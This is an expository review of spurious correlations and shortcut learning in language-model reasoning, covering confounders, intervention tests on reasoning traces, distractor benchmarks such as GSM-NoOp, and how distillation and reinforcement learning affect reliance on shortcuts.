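# Spurious Correlations in Language-Model Reasoning and Whether Reasoning Training Suppresses Them

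## Spurious correlations and how reasoning models are trained

In a spurious correlation, a feature of the data tends to accompany the right answer but is not what makes it right. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a program that sorts birds by background will score well on ordinary photographs but misclassify a duck in a field. Language models have the same weakness on reasoning tasks. A model can answer a mathematics or logic problem from such features and still write a sound-looking reasoning trace (the text between the question and the final answer, also called chain of thought).

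Developers train models for reasoning in several stages, which may affect a model's reliance on spurious correlations differently. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) concluded that training a model to copy a stronger model's reasoning increases this reliance, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduces it. Later work supports part of that conclusion and contradicts part of it. Most of the training experiments use open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about the largest commercial systems.

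### Features, shortcuts and confounders

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the bird example to define its terms. Genuine features are the ones that are relevant to the task as its designers intend it and that determine the right answer. A correlation between any other feature and the answer is spurious, however strong it is. Which features are genuine depends on the task. If the task were to sort pictures by habitat, the water would be the genuine feature and the plumage the spurious one. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds do live near water. Others arise when people collect the data, for instance if every waterbird picture happens to carry a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does.

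A shortcut is a way of answering that relies on a spurious correlation instead of the genuine features. For reasoning tasks, it makes sense to count recall as a shortcut too, since a model trained on a problem can reproduce the answer without deriving it.

In text, spurious features can be trivial. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) deliberately added some to training data in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. In one of their examples, 90% of the correct answers contain an irrelevant date such as 1947 and none of the incorrect answers do, so a model could learn to associate dates with correct answers. In another, the correct answers to arithmetic problems are all between 1 and 5.

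Many spurious correlations come from a confounder, a common cause of two things that have no effect on each other. For example, a warm day (A) might make both high ice-cream sales (B) and a burglary (C) more likely, even though ice-cream sales have no effect on burglary. Suppose each variable is either 0 or 1, and A is 1 half of the time. When A is 1, B is 1 with probability 0.8 and C is 1 with probability 0.9. When A is 0, those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1.

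Anyone who observes B = 1 learns something about A. By Bayes' rule, P(A=1 | B=1) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, and so

P(C=1 | B=1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The same sum for B = 0 gives 0.26, so B is a decent predictor of C. Now suppose somebody sets B to 1 from outside, by giving ice cream away whatever the weather. This is an intervention, and its notation is do(B=1). It cuts the link from A to B, which means that B no longer carries any news about A, and A keeps its original odds of one half:

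P(C=1 | do(B=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Setting B to 0 also gives 0.5. The entire gap between 0.74 and 0.26 came from the confounder.

Causal modelling of this kind goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. Machine-learning papers often use "confounder" loosely to mean the shortcut feature itself, which here would be B. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping the word for the common cause. Shortcuts can also arise without a confounder, because an effect predicts its cause until something else determines the effect.

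### A shortcut in logic puzzles, and how it came to light

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found a shortcut that nobody had deliberately put in the data. They trained BERT, a small, older language model, on logic puzzles in very simple English. Each puzzle gives some facts about Alice, some rules (if she is smart and cautious, she is sad) and a query, which the model has to label true or false. Zhang and colleagues constructed a set of weights that works through the rules one step per layer, which proves that BERT has the capacity to solve the puzzles correctly.

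The shortcut is the number of rules. Extra rules can only add ways to prove a statement, so a query is more likely to be true in a puzzle with more rules. In one of the datasets, the query was true in 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. But the answer to any particular puzzle depends on whether the query follows from its facts and rules, not on how many rules it has.

Two generators produced the puzzles. One draws facts and rules at random and then works out what follows from them. The other first decides which statements are true and then draws facts and rules to fit. Both can produce every puzzle in the space, and the logic is the same in both. After training on puzzles from the first generator, BERT got 95.5% of the hardest ones right, those that take six steps of reasoning, when the test puzzles came from the same generator. On puzzles from the other generator it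 got 57.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

More tests on the familiar kind of puzzle would not have exposed the problem. Familiar test questions carry the same correlations as the training questions, so a method that exploits the correlations and a method that solves the task can both score well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could therefore separate the two classes by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Only pictures that break the pattern can show which of these it uses. When Geirhos and colleagues controlled for location, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

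The variables A, B and C in the earlier example behave the same way. A model that guesses C from B is right 74% of the time, and a model that guesses C from A is right 90% of the time. If we reverse the link between A and B, so that B is 1 with probability 0.2 when A is 1 and 0.8 when A is 0, and change nothing else, the accuracy of guessing from B falls to 26% while the accuracy of guessing from A stays at 90%.

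A fall in accuracy shows that something the model relied on has changed, but not what. To test one possibility, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the first dataset in which the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the label. Accuracy on the hardest puzzles fell from 95.5% to 88.3%, so BERT did use the rule count, but the count explains only part of the fall to 57.3%. Training on the balanced version raised that 57.3% to 68.1%, leaving most of the gap. Other statistics, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules, also help predict the label, and balancing them all at once soon becomes impractical. Balancing just one combination of values of three such features would have required generating at least 55.6 times as many puzzles.

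Related failures persist in today's models, which are far more capable than BERT, a model that wrote no reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 well-known riddles and on a twin of each with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the twin he rides out on Monday, so explaining it only takes counting the days. The models got 84.9% of the riddles right and 50.7% of the twins, while 100 human participants got 50.5% and 80.5%. The better the models could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more often they solved it and the more often they failed its twin, which is hard to explain without recall. None of the models ran in an extended-reasoning mode, so the experiment doesn't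 show whether a long reasoning trace would have corrected the errors.

It is also easy to overestimate how often models rely on recall. In *MemoReason* (2026), four models answered questions about documents that kept familiar names but had new numbers and dates. If the models were relying on memory, their wrong answers should have matched the old facts, but by the paper's measure only 1.95% to 3.22% did. That average counts questions with no wrong answers as zero, which lowers it. In *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026), six models did worse on hard rewrites of competition-style math problems than on simple rewrites, but the mix of techniques in their solutions also moved further from the original mix, so they had not just repeated the old method.

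### Two questions about causal structure

The phrase "causal structure" covers two different questions in this literature, and they are easy to run together.

One question is what causes the model's own answer. Fu and colleagues treat the prompt, the reasoning and the answer as variables, and change one while holding the others fixed to see whether the answer changes. Ideally the prompt determines the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. But irrelevant material in the prompt, such as a remark that favours a wrong option, may affect the answer directly. Or the answer may not respond to changes in either the prompt or the reasoning, which they read as a sign of memorisation. A model's own explanation is a poor guide to what caused its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as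 it added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying digits.

The other question is whether a model handles causes correctly in a problem that is about causes. One way to test this is to tell the model the story of A, B and C, ask what happens to burglaries if somebody gives ice cream away, and see whether it answers 0.5 or 0.74. Benchmarks such as CLadder and Corr2Cause test this kind of reasoning, and Fu and colleagues explicitly distinguish their work from these benchmarks.

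A model might answer a causal problem correctly by recalling 0.5 from a textbook, without using its written reasoning. It might also work step by step to 0.74, a wrong answer that its reasoning did produce. Fu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning gives models "enhanced causal reasoning capabilities", but their evidence concerns what causes the models' answers. It does not show that the models have become better at problems about causes.

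### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. Nobody labels which regularities matter, so the model learns spurious ones along with genuine ones, and some end up easier for it to detect than others.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model example prompts with finished responses and adjust it to make each token of those responses more probable. If the responses share an incidental habit, such as including a stray date, SFT also trains the model to reproduce it.

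Preference training uses comparisons between responses instead of a single example answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of several responses is best, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements. The language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The responses people prefer are not always correct. In Shuieh and colleagues' tests with the planted features described earlier, DPO and a related method beat SFT on arithmetic, but SFT did better on most of the tasks that asked questions about a document.

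Distillation is a form of SFT in which the example responses are reasoning traces from a stronger model, the teacher. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is the base model Qwen2.5-32B trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Distillation is a quick way to make a small model (the student) much more accurate. However, the student is trained only on the teacher's text, with no indication of which steps in a trace the answer depended on.

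In outcome-based reinforcement learning, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model learns from its own attempts at a problem instead of copying text. A program checks each final answer and rewards the correct ones. GRPO, the most common algorithm, scores each attempt against the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. Because the program doesn't check the reasoning, a shortcut loses reward when it leads to a wrong answer but gets as much as a valid derivation when it leads to a right one.

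Older evidence gives some reason to doubt that reinforcement learning inherently favours genuine features. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small model, on prompts in which a genuine and a spurious feature always appeared together. The model tended to rely on whichever feature was easier to detect. The reward came from another model's sentiment rating rather than a check for a correct answer, so the result suggests a possible problem for RLVR but doesn't establish one.

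Models usually go through several of these stages. DeepSeek-R1 combines distillation with RLVR, and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview is a distilled model that was then trained with GRPO. Comparing two finished models therefore means comparing their entire training histories. To isolate one stage's effect on shortcuts, an experiment has to keep the starting model and the problems the same. Fu and colleagues did this when they trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B on the same mathematics problems, one by distillation and the other by RLVR.

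## How reliance on spurious correlations is measured

To compare models trained in different ways, researchers need to measure how much each relies on spurious correlations. Fu and colleagues used two methods. They ran the intervention test described earlier, editing the prompt or the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. They also added irrelevant numbers to mathematics problems and measured how far the model's accuracy fell.

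### Editing the prompt or the reasoning

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, developed the editing method for ordinary language models. Their three variables are the instruction Z (the prompt), the written steps X and the answer Y. For reasoning models, Fu and colleagues, who include Bao, added a fourth variable, the thinking T, which is the long exploratory text that a model such as DeepSeek-R1 produces before its written steps. T and X together make up the reasoning trace.

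A language model can draw on anything earlier in the text, so its answer could depend on Z, T and X all at once, and only an experiment can show which of them it does depend on. The experimenters first let the model respond normally and keep what it wrote. Then they edit one part and have the model produce the answer again.

Bao and colleagues corrupt the written steps in the model's own solution. They replace the numbers in solutions to mathematics problems with random digits and negate the last third of the statements in solutions to logic problems. Fu and colleagues also put random content into the thinking. They test the prompt by adding a remark such as "I think the answer is w", where w is a wrong answer. The question stays the same throughout, so a model can always try to solve it from scratch.

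The size of the effect depends partly on how experimenters corrupt the reasoning trace, as well as on how much the model relies on it. Bao and colleagues found that negating statements at the beginning or middle of a solution had little effect on the answer. When they mixed up names or shuffled the steps, the models typically ignored the damaged reasoning and started a new line of their own. The researchers settled on a corruption that changed answers but kept the model following the reasoning it was given.

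Corrupting T has a further complication because the thinking normally shapes the written steps, but this test keeps those steps fixed. If they already contain a full solution, corrupting the thinking may have no effect, even if the model could not have written the steps without that thinking.

### From accuracy to a causal structure

The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average change that an intervention produces. For the written steps it is

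ATE = E(Y | Z, T, do(X)) − E(Y | Z, T),

where E stands for the average. Y counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the ATE is simply the change in accuracy. Since all their interventions are meant to do harm, Fu and colleagues report losses as positive numbers and count any gain as zero.

A model that starts at 90% accuracy can lose more accuracy than one that starts at 70%. To make the two comparable, Fu and colleagues divide the ATE by the model's original accuracy, which is the largest possible loss. They call the result the relative average treatment effect, or R-ATE.

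For example, DeepSeek-R1 normally gets 0.990 of a set of 500 three-digit multiplications right. Its accuracy is 0.988 with random thinking, 0.652 with random steps and 0.982 with the planted hint. That gives three R-ATEs:

- Random thinking: (0.990 − 0.988) / 0.990 = 0.2%
- Random steps: (0.990 − 0.652) / 0.990 = 34.1%
- Planted hint: (0.990 − 0.982) / 0.990 = 0.8%

Fu and colleagues caution that R-ATEs can be compared between models but not between interventions. R-ATEs therefore do not show that the written steps matter forty times as much to DeepSeek-R1 as the prompt does.

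Some of these changes could be noise, so Fu and colleagues use McNemar's test, which compares results on the same problems before and after an intervention. The test counts only the problems whose result changed. If the intervention had no effect, about half of these should go from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. When it is below 0.01, Fu and colleagues draw an edge, an arrow from the part they changed to the answer. On multiplication, only the random steps meet that standard.

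A model has one of four structures on a given task, depending on which edges are present. For reasoning models, an effect of either T or X counts as an effect of the trace.

| Structure | Trace affects answer | Prompt affects answer directly | Interpretation by Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons its way to the answer |
| Common cause | No | Yes | The trace explains an answer the model already favoured |
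| Full connection | Yes | Yes | The model partly reasons and partly explains |
| Isolation | No | No | The model has memorised the answer |

DeepSeek-R1 therefore has the ideal structure on multiplication, a causal chain, in which the prompt produces the trace and the trace produces the answer. In a common-cause structure, the prompt produces both the trace and the answer directly, as a warm day raises both ice-cream sales and burglary.

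GPT-4 shows this pattern on six-digit addition. Its normal accuracy is 0.998, which becomes 0.994 with random steps and 0.826 with the planted hint. Fu and colleagues list R-ATEs of 0.6% and 17.4%, and only the effect of the hint is significant. (Those percentages use a baseline of 1.000 instead of 0.998, because GPT-4 got every sum right in a control run where Bao and colleagues handed its own steps back to it.)

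Other evidence suggests that GPT-4 wasn't using its written steps for addition. Bao and colleagues found that 74.4% of the sums had incorrect steps followed by a correct answer, and GPT-4 got 99.6% right when told to answer without any steps. On three-digit multiplication, however, it got only 48.8% right without steps, and corrupting the steps cut its accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0%. GPT-4 therefore had a causal chain from steps to answer on multiplication, where it needed the steps.

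But a causal chain doesn't guarantee that the steps and the answer agree. On the same multiplication problems, 17.8% of GPT-4's responses had correct steps but a wrong answer, or wrong steps but a correct answer. In most of these, it worked out the partial products correctly and then failed to combine them. The rate was only 6% on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles where Bao and colleagues found a full connection.

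### Where the four labels mislead

DeepSeek-R1 is assigned a flawed structure on addition and the ideal one on multiplication because of a difference of only five problems in 500. The planted hint lowered its accuracy on 500 additions from 0.996 to 0.978, an R-ATE of 1.8%. This effect was significant, so the label became full connection. The hint led to nine fewer correct answers on addition and four fewer on multiplication. If nine problems go from right to wrong and none go the other way, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004. With four problems, it is 0.125.

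The same label also covers much larger effects. The untuned base version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, has a full connection on ProofWriter, where the hint removed 87.8% of its accuracy. The R-ATE shows how much larger this effect is than DeepSeek-R1's 1.8%, but counting the tasks with each structure does not.

Fu and colleagues treat a non-significant result as the absence of an edge, but it only means that zero effect is possible, and there may still be a real one. On FOLIO, a set of 204 logic problems, random steps lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 0.686 to 0.637, a relative drop of 7.1% that was counted as no edge. The net loss is ten problems. That would have been significant if every change had been from right to wrong, so at least two problems must have changed from wrong to right. Suppose 20 became wrong and 10 became right, which would give a p-value of about 0.1. With the same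 proportions on 500 problems, the p-value would drop below 0.01 and the test would find an edge.

This problem affects the isolation label most, because that label depends on non-significant results for both the trace and the prompt. GPT-4 gets it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, because random steps only reduced its accuracy from 0.946 to 0.932. GPT-4 more likely repaired the damaged arithmetic or solved the problems again than recited memorised answers. Bao and colleagues found that it got just 49.6% of these problems right when it had to answer directly, so it can't have been reciting the answers to most of them.

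Bao and colleagues had also tried the opposite intervention, giving the model a correct solution in place of its own. On GSM8K this significantly raised GPT-4's accuracy, from 0.948 to 1.000, so they classed GPT-4 on that task as a causal chain. Fu and colleagues left this test out. Both papers cover four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2) on the same six tasks, but seven of the 24 labels differ between their tables, and the number of causal chains rises from four to six.

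Llama2-7B, the smaller of the two Llama models, shows isolation on three-digit multiplication, where it got one problem in 500 right. It has almost no accuracy to lose, and because Y records only whether an answer is right, a switch from one wrong answer to another doesn't change Y. The model clearly hasn't memorised the answers, and Bao and colleagues allowed for such cases when they described isolation as meaning that the answer either comes from the question alone or is random.

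Counting accuracy gains as zero can also hide an effect. When GPT-3.5 had two worked examples in its prompt, corrupting its steps on addition raised its accuracy from 0.638 to 0.700. Bao and colleagues found this gain significant and drew an edge from the steps to the answer. Fu and colleagues counted it as zero and drew no edge, although the steps clearly influenced the answer, if only by lowering accuracy.

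On the prompt side, one kind of planted hint represents all irrelevant content, so a model that resists the hint may still be sensitive to something else in the prompt. The earlier paper also reworded the instructions, for example by asking the model to solve the problem as a chef or a detective would. Rewording lowered the score of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from an exam, by 29.5 percentage points, while the hint lowered it by 10.5. GPT-3.5 on addition lost 25.0 points from rewording and 55.4 from the hint. The hint also isn't entirely irrelevant, because people who volunteer an answer are often right. Giving it some weight could be sensible when a problem is hard for the model.

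A more basic limitation is that a causal chain means only that the answer follows from the trace, and a spurious feature may have shaped the trace itself. For instance, if a modern model used a version of BERT's rule-counting shortcut, letting the number of rules influence which steps it wrote and then answering according to those steps, these interventions would miss it because the causal chain would be perfect. Detecting this influence requires changing the problem and letting the model write a new trace.

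### Adding a distractor to the problem

A simple way to change the problem is to add a distractor, which is material irrelevant to the answer. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called GSM-IC by adding one irrelevant sentence at a time to 100 problems from GSM8K, using templates that varied the sentence's topic, names and numbers. One problem says that Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and asks for Jessica's age. The added sentence gives the age of Claire's father twenty years ago as a multiple of Jessica's, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

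With step-by-step prompting, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of those with a distractor. The 95.0% is somewhat inflated because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. For only 6% of the original problems, the model gave the right answer with every distractor they tested. Distractor sentences on the same topic as the problem lowered accuracy the most, to 63.1%, compared with 80.7% for sentences on an unrelated topic.

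Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made the distractors harder to dismiss. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A variant called GSM-NoOp adds a statement that sounds relevant but requires no arithmetic. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Their size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and Llama3-8B subtracted five and answered 185.

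The editing method would miss this failure. The subtraction appears in the written steps and the answer follows from it, so the trace could fully determine the answer even though the trace contains the mistake.

Mirzadeh and colleagues think the cause is probably a pattern in the training data. If practice problems contain only the information needed to solve them, turning every statement into an operation usually works. They noticed that models tended to read "discount" as multiplication, whatever the context. Worked examples often didn't help. Some models did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem that left out the distractor, although a few weaker models improved considerably.

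The NoOp gap expresses the damage as a share of the original accuracy:

NoOp gap = (accuracy without distractors − accuracy with distractors) / accuracy without distractors.

GPT-4o, for instance, scored 94.9% on the ordinary versions and 63.1% on GSM-NoOp. Its gap is (94.9 − 63.1) / 94.9 = 33.5%. The gaps below use the same formula and the scores that Mirzadeh and colleagues report.

| Model | Without distractors | With distractors | Points lost | NoOp gap |
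|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 8.2% | 4.7% | 3.5 | 42.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 | 33.5% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 | 30.2% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 | 16.5% |

Gemma 2B lost the fewest points but had a larger gap than GPT-4o because it solved few problems to begin with. OpenAI's o1-preview had the smallest gap, about half that of GPT-4o. It still made similar mistakes, such as cutting today's prices in one problem by 10% because they had been 10% lower last year.

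These models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are not a good guide to how current systems would do. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models were still significantly sensitive to distractors. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, builds each problem from a graph of the required steps, which lets them control exactly where the irrelevant material goes. They also found that training on problems with strong distractors improved performance, even on problems unlike those in training.

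Fu and colleagues applied the idea to MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems harder than those in GSM8K. They had GPT-4.1-mini add one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each problem and called the result Math500-Noop. One original problem defines f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2) and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0). The altered version adds "and given that a = 7 and b = −5". Neither letter appears anywhere else, so the answer is still 2 + 5/3 + 1 = 14/3.

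A model can dismiss these extra conditions by noticing that the function doesn't contain a or b, but dismissing the small kiwis takes some understanding of what the question is about. A gap on Math500-Noop is therefore not comparable with one on GSM-NoOp. A model that writes distractors may also accidentally change the problem, in which case a response that correctly takes the new condition into account will count as an error. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that their added sentences left the solutions unchanged.

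Fu and colleagues compare distillation with reinforcement learning, measuring spurious reliance by the gap in accuracy between problems with and without distractors. They also look for high accuracy on both versions, because a model that fails most problems either way may have a small gap too.

The gap is also sensitive to sampling noise. Suppose a model scores 60% on MATH500 and 50% on Math500-Noop, for a gap of 16.7%. With 500 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and a change of that size in the Math500-Noop score would move the gap by 3.7 points. A difference of a few points between two models' gaps is therefore weak evidence that one relies on spurious features more than the other.

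### Why a distractor lowers accuracy

Even a large and reliable gap shows only that irrelevant material distracts the model. Fu and colleagues interpret this as reliance on spurious correlations, and the explanation that Mirzadeh and colleagues propose would support that interpretation. If nearly every number in the training problems was needed for the answer, a number's presence in a problem is a spurious sign that it belongs in the calculation. But neither paper tests whether the training data has this property, and distractors could hurt performance in other ways.

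Extra text may interfere with a model's predictions whatever the text contains. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B completed factual sentences after reading an unrelated passage or a string of random tokens. Both slightly lowered the score the model gave to the correct next token, though the instruction-tuned version was an exception. A learned correlation seems unlikely to explain the effect of random tokens. Related context sometimes helped. After the sentence "In Russia, the primary language is Russian", the model's top completions for the language people speak in Argentina shifted from "love" and "football" towards "Spanish".

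A model may also assume that whoever wrote the problem included each fact for a reason. Shi and colleagues tested a version of this by telling code-davinci-002 to feel free to ignore irrelevant information. Its accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the accuracy lost to distractors. That part of the loss seems to reflect how the model understood the task, since the instruction didn't help it with the mathematics. Sampling 20 solutions and taking the most common answer raised accuracy further, to 88.1%. This suggests that a distractor often makes the model less reliable without preventing it from finding the right solution.

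The errors don't always involve the irrelevant number. In another GSM-IC problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the model has to work out what a year's supply costs. The distractor is a sentence about her neighbour buying shampoo every 10 months. Code-davinci-002 answered $96, which is $8 times 12. It didn't use the 10, but it failed to account for each bar lasting two months, a mistake it hadn't made on the original problem. A habit of using every available number would explain the subtracted kiwis, but it wouldn't explain this error. Yang and colleagues also found that distractors affect both arithmetic accuracy and the choice of steps.

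To show that a learned correlation causes the gap, an experimenter would have to change the correlation in the training data and see whether the gap changes too, much as balancing the number of rules did for BERT. Training on problems with distractors comes close to this, because it breaks the link between a number's presence in a problem and its use in the solution. The correlation account predicts the improvement that Yang and colleagues report. However, the same training could also teach a model to filter out irrelevant text in general, which would shrink the gap even if something else had caused it.

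## What a model learns from a teacher's reasoning traces

Distillation trains a student to reproduce a teacher's text one token at a time. Suppose the question is x, and the teacher's trace and answer together consist of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. The student's loss is

L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

where P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. Training lowers L by making the teacher's tokens more probable.

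The loss weights every token equally, regardless of whether a different token would have changed the answer. A digit that the answer depends on and a filler word each add 0.69 to the loss if the student gives them a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives them 0.9.

The answer is also a tiny part of the text. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, found that Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote an average of 12,720 tokens per problem on AIME 2024. The answers in this mathematics competition are whole numbers of at most three digits. When a student model trains on traces this long, almost all of the tokens in the loss come from the reasoning.

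A student can still learn to derive the answer by imitating a teacher's traces. Each line of a valid derivation follows from earlier ones, so a student that can do the arithmetic predicts the next line better than one that can't. But learning any spurious correlation that helps predict the next token also lowers the loss, and may be easier.

### How a student inherits a shortcut

A simple model shows what imitation does to a shortcut. Suppose a teacher has two ways of solving a certain type of problem. In a share q of its traces it works through the genuine derivation, and in the rest it takes a shortcut. The student uses the derivation with probability p. Assume for now that the student can carry out both strategies and that the text makes clear which one the teacher used. The average loss from the choice of strategy is

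L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

Let the student's share be p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the number that training adjusts, and let the teacher's share be q. The slope of the loss with respect to θ is p − q, so each training step changes θ in proportion to q − p. The student's share therefore rises when it is below the teacher's, falls when it is above, and settles at p = q.

If q is 0.7, distillation will make a student that starts at p = 0.2 use the derivation more often and one that starts at p = 0.9 use it less often. Distillation can therefore reduce a student's reliance on shortcuts if the teacher relies on them less than the student did. The success rates of the two strategies don't appear in the calculation. If the teacher uses a shortcut in 30% of its traces, the student will too, whether the shortcut is right 40% or 90% of the time.

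Developers often discard the traces that end in a wrong answer, which brings the success rates back in. If the derivation is right with probability r_g and the shortcut with probability r_s, the derivation's share of the remaining traces is

q′ = q·r_g / (q·r_g + (1 − q)·r_s).

With q = 0.7, r_g = 0.8 and r_s = 0.4, this is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.12), or about 0.82. Filtering cuts the shortcut's share from 30% to about 18%, and the student's shortcut use now settles at that lower share.

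The benefit of filtering depends on how often the shortcut fails. If the shortcut and the derivation are equally accurate, filtering changes nothing. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time and the derivation 80%, filtering raises the shortcut's share from 30% to 32.5%. The shortcut could be more accurate when the problems resemble the data it came from, or when the derivation is long and the teacher makes mistakes in it. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) sort a teacher's traces by whether the answer is right, but acknowledge that a trace with a right answer can still contain flawed logic.

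### Planted patterns in the training data

Shuieh and colleagues come close to testing this model in their experiments with planted correlations. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, each with a spurious pattern in 10% or 90% of the examples. They used SFT, DPO and KTO on every combination of model and dataset. KTO is a preference method that learns from responses marked as good or bad instead of from pairs. The responses were short answers and worked solutions, not a reasoning model's long traces, so the experiments are about imitation in general.

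In one dataset of questions about documents, the planted pattern was a refusal, with "no answer" given as the correct response. On average, the models got 46.5% of the test questions right after SFT with this pattern in 10% of the examples, and 10.8% with it in 90% of them.

The two-strategy model roughly predicts this collapse. If the first group of students refused 10% of the time, they must have been right on 46.5 / 0.9 = 51.7% of the questions they answered. Students that refused 90% of the time would then score about 5%. The actual score is a little higher, perhaps because some questions really had no answer in the document.

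Other patterns did no visible harm. When the share of correct answers with a stray date went from 10% to 90%, accuracy after SFT rose slightly, from 39.9% to 42.3%. The students may still have learned to add stray dates, since a needless date doesn't make an answer wrong and so wouldn't lower accuracy.

On arithmetic problems, accuracy after SFT also rose, from 53.8% to 64.3%, when more of the training answers were between 1 and 5. In the dataset's published example, a word problem about baseball cards has the answer 20, and an added instruction to divide by 20 reduces it to 1. The solution works through the original problem before dividing, so a student model that copied it would still practise the derivation, even if it also learned that answers tend to be small.

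Refusals reduced DPO's accuracy much less, from 30.9% to 28.4%, while KTO's fell from 30.7% to 20.0%. Comparing good and bad responses may protect a model from spurious patterns, but the difference may also come from the amount of training. SFT used a learning rate nearly seven times that of DPO and went through the data three times instead of once. DPO's average accuracy stayed between 28% and 32% on all the document datasets, whatever the planted pattern, as we would expect if it had changed the models very little.

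### How a student could end up worse than its teacher

In the two-strategy model, the student relies on shortcuts as much as the teacher does. If a distilled student relies on them more than its teacher, one of the model's assumptions must be false.

The student may be too small to carry out the derivation. Suppose it copies the teacher's choice of strategy exactly and begins a derivation in 70% of its traces, but can complete only half of those derivations. In the other half, it keeps writing text that looks like a derivation but gets the numbers by a shortcut. It would then rely on shortcuts in 65% of its traces, made up of the 35% that only look like derivations and the 30% that never begin one.

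Alternatively, the trace may leave out the teacher's real reasons for its answer. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it left out part of what it had done. Xie and colleagues argue that many teacher traces fail to justify the answer or add nothing to what the question already says. A student that learns from such a trace can't predict the answer from the reasoning, so it learns to predict it from the question. At test time, it may write sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer, or faulty reasoning followed by a right one.

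A similar problem occurs in robotics and game playing when an agent learns to act by copying an expert. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) named it in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The expert brakes for a pedestrian ahead. But someone who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a learner that can see the dashboard can predict the expert's braking very well from the light. When this learner drives, it fails to brake for pedestrians, because the light stays off until somebody brakes. If the dashboard is covered, the learner has less information but drives better, because it has to look for the pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games by letting the learner see the expert's previous action.

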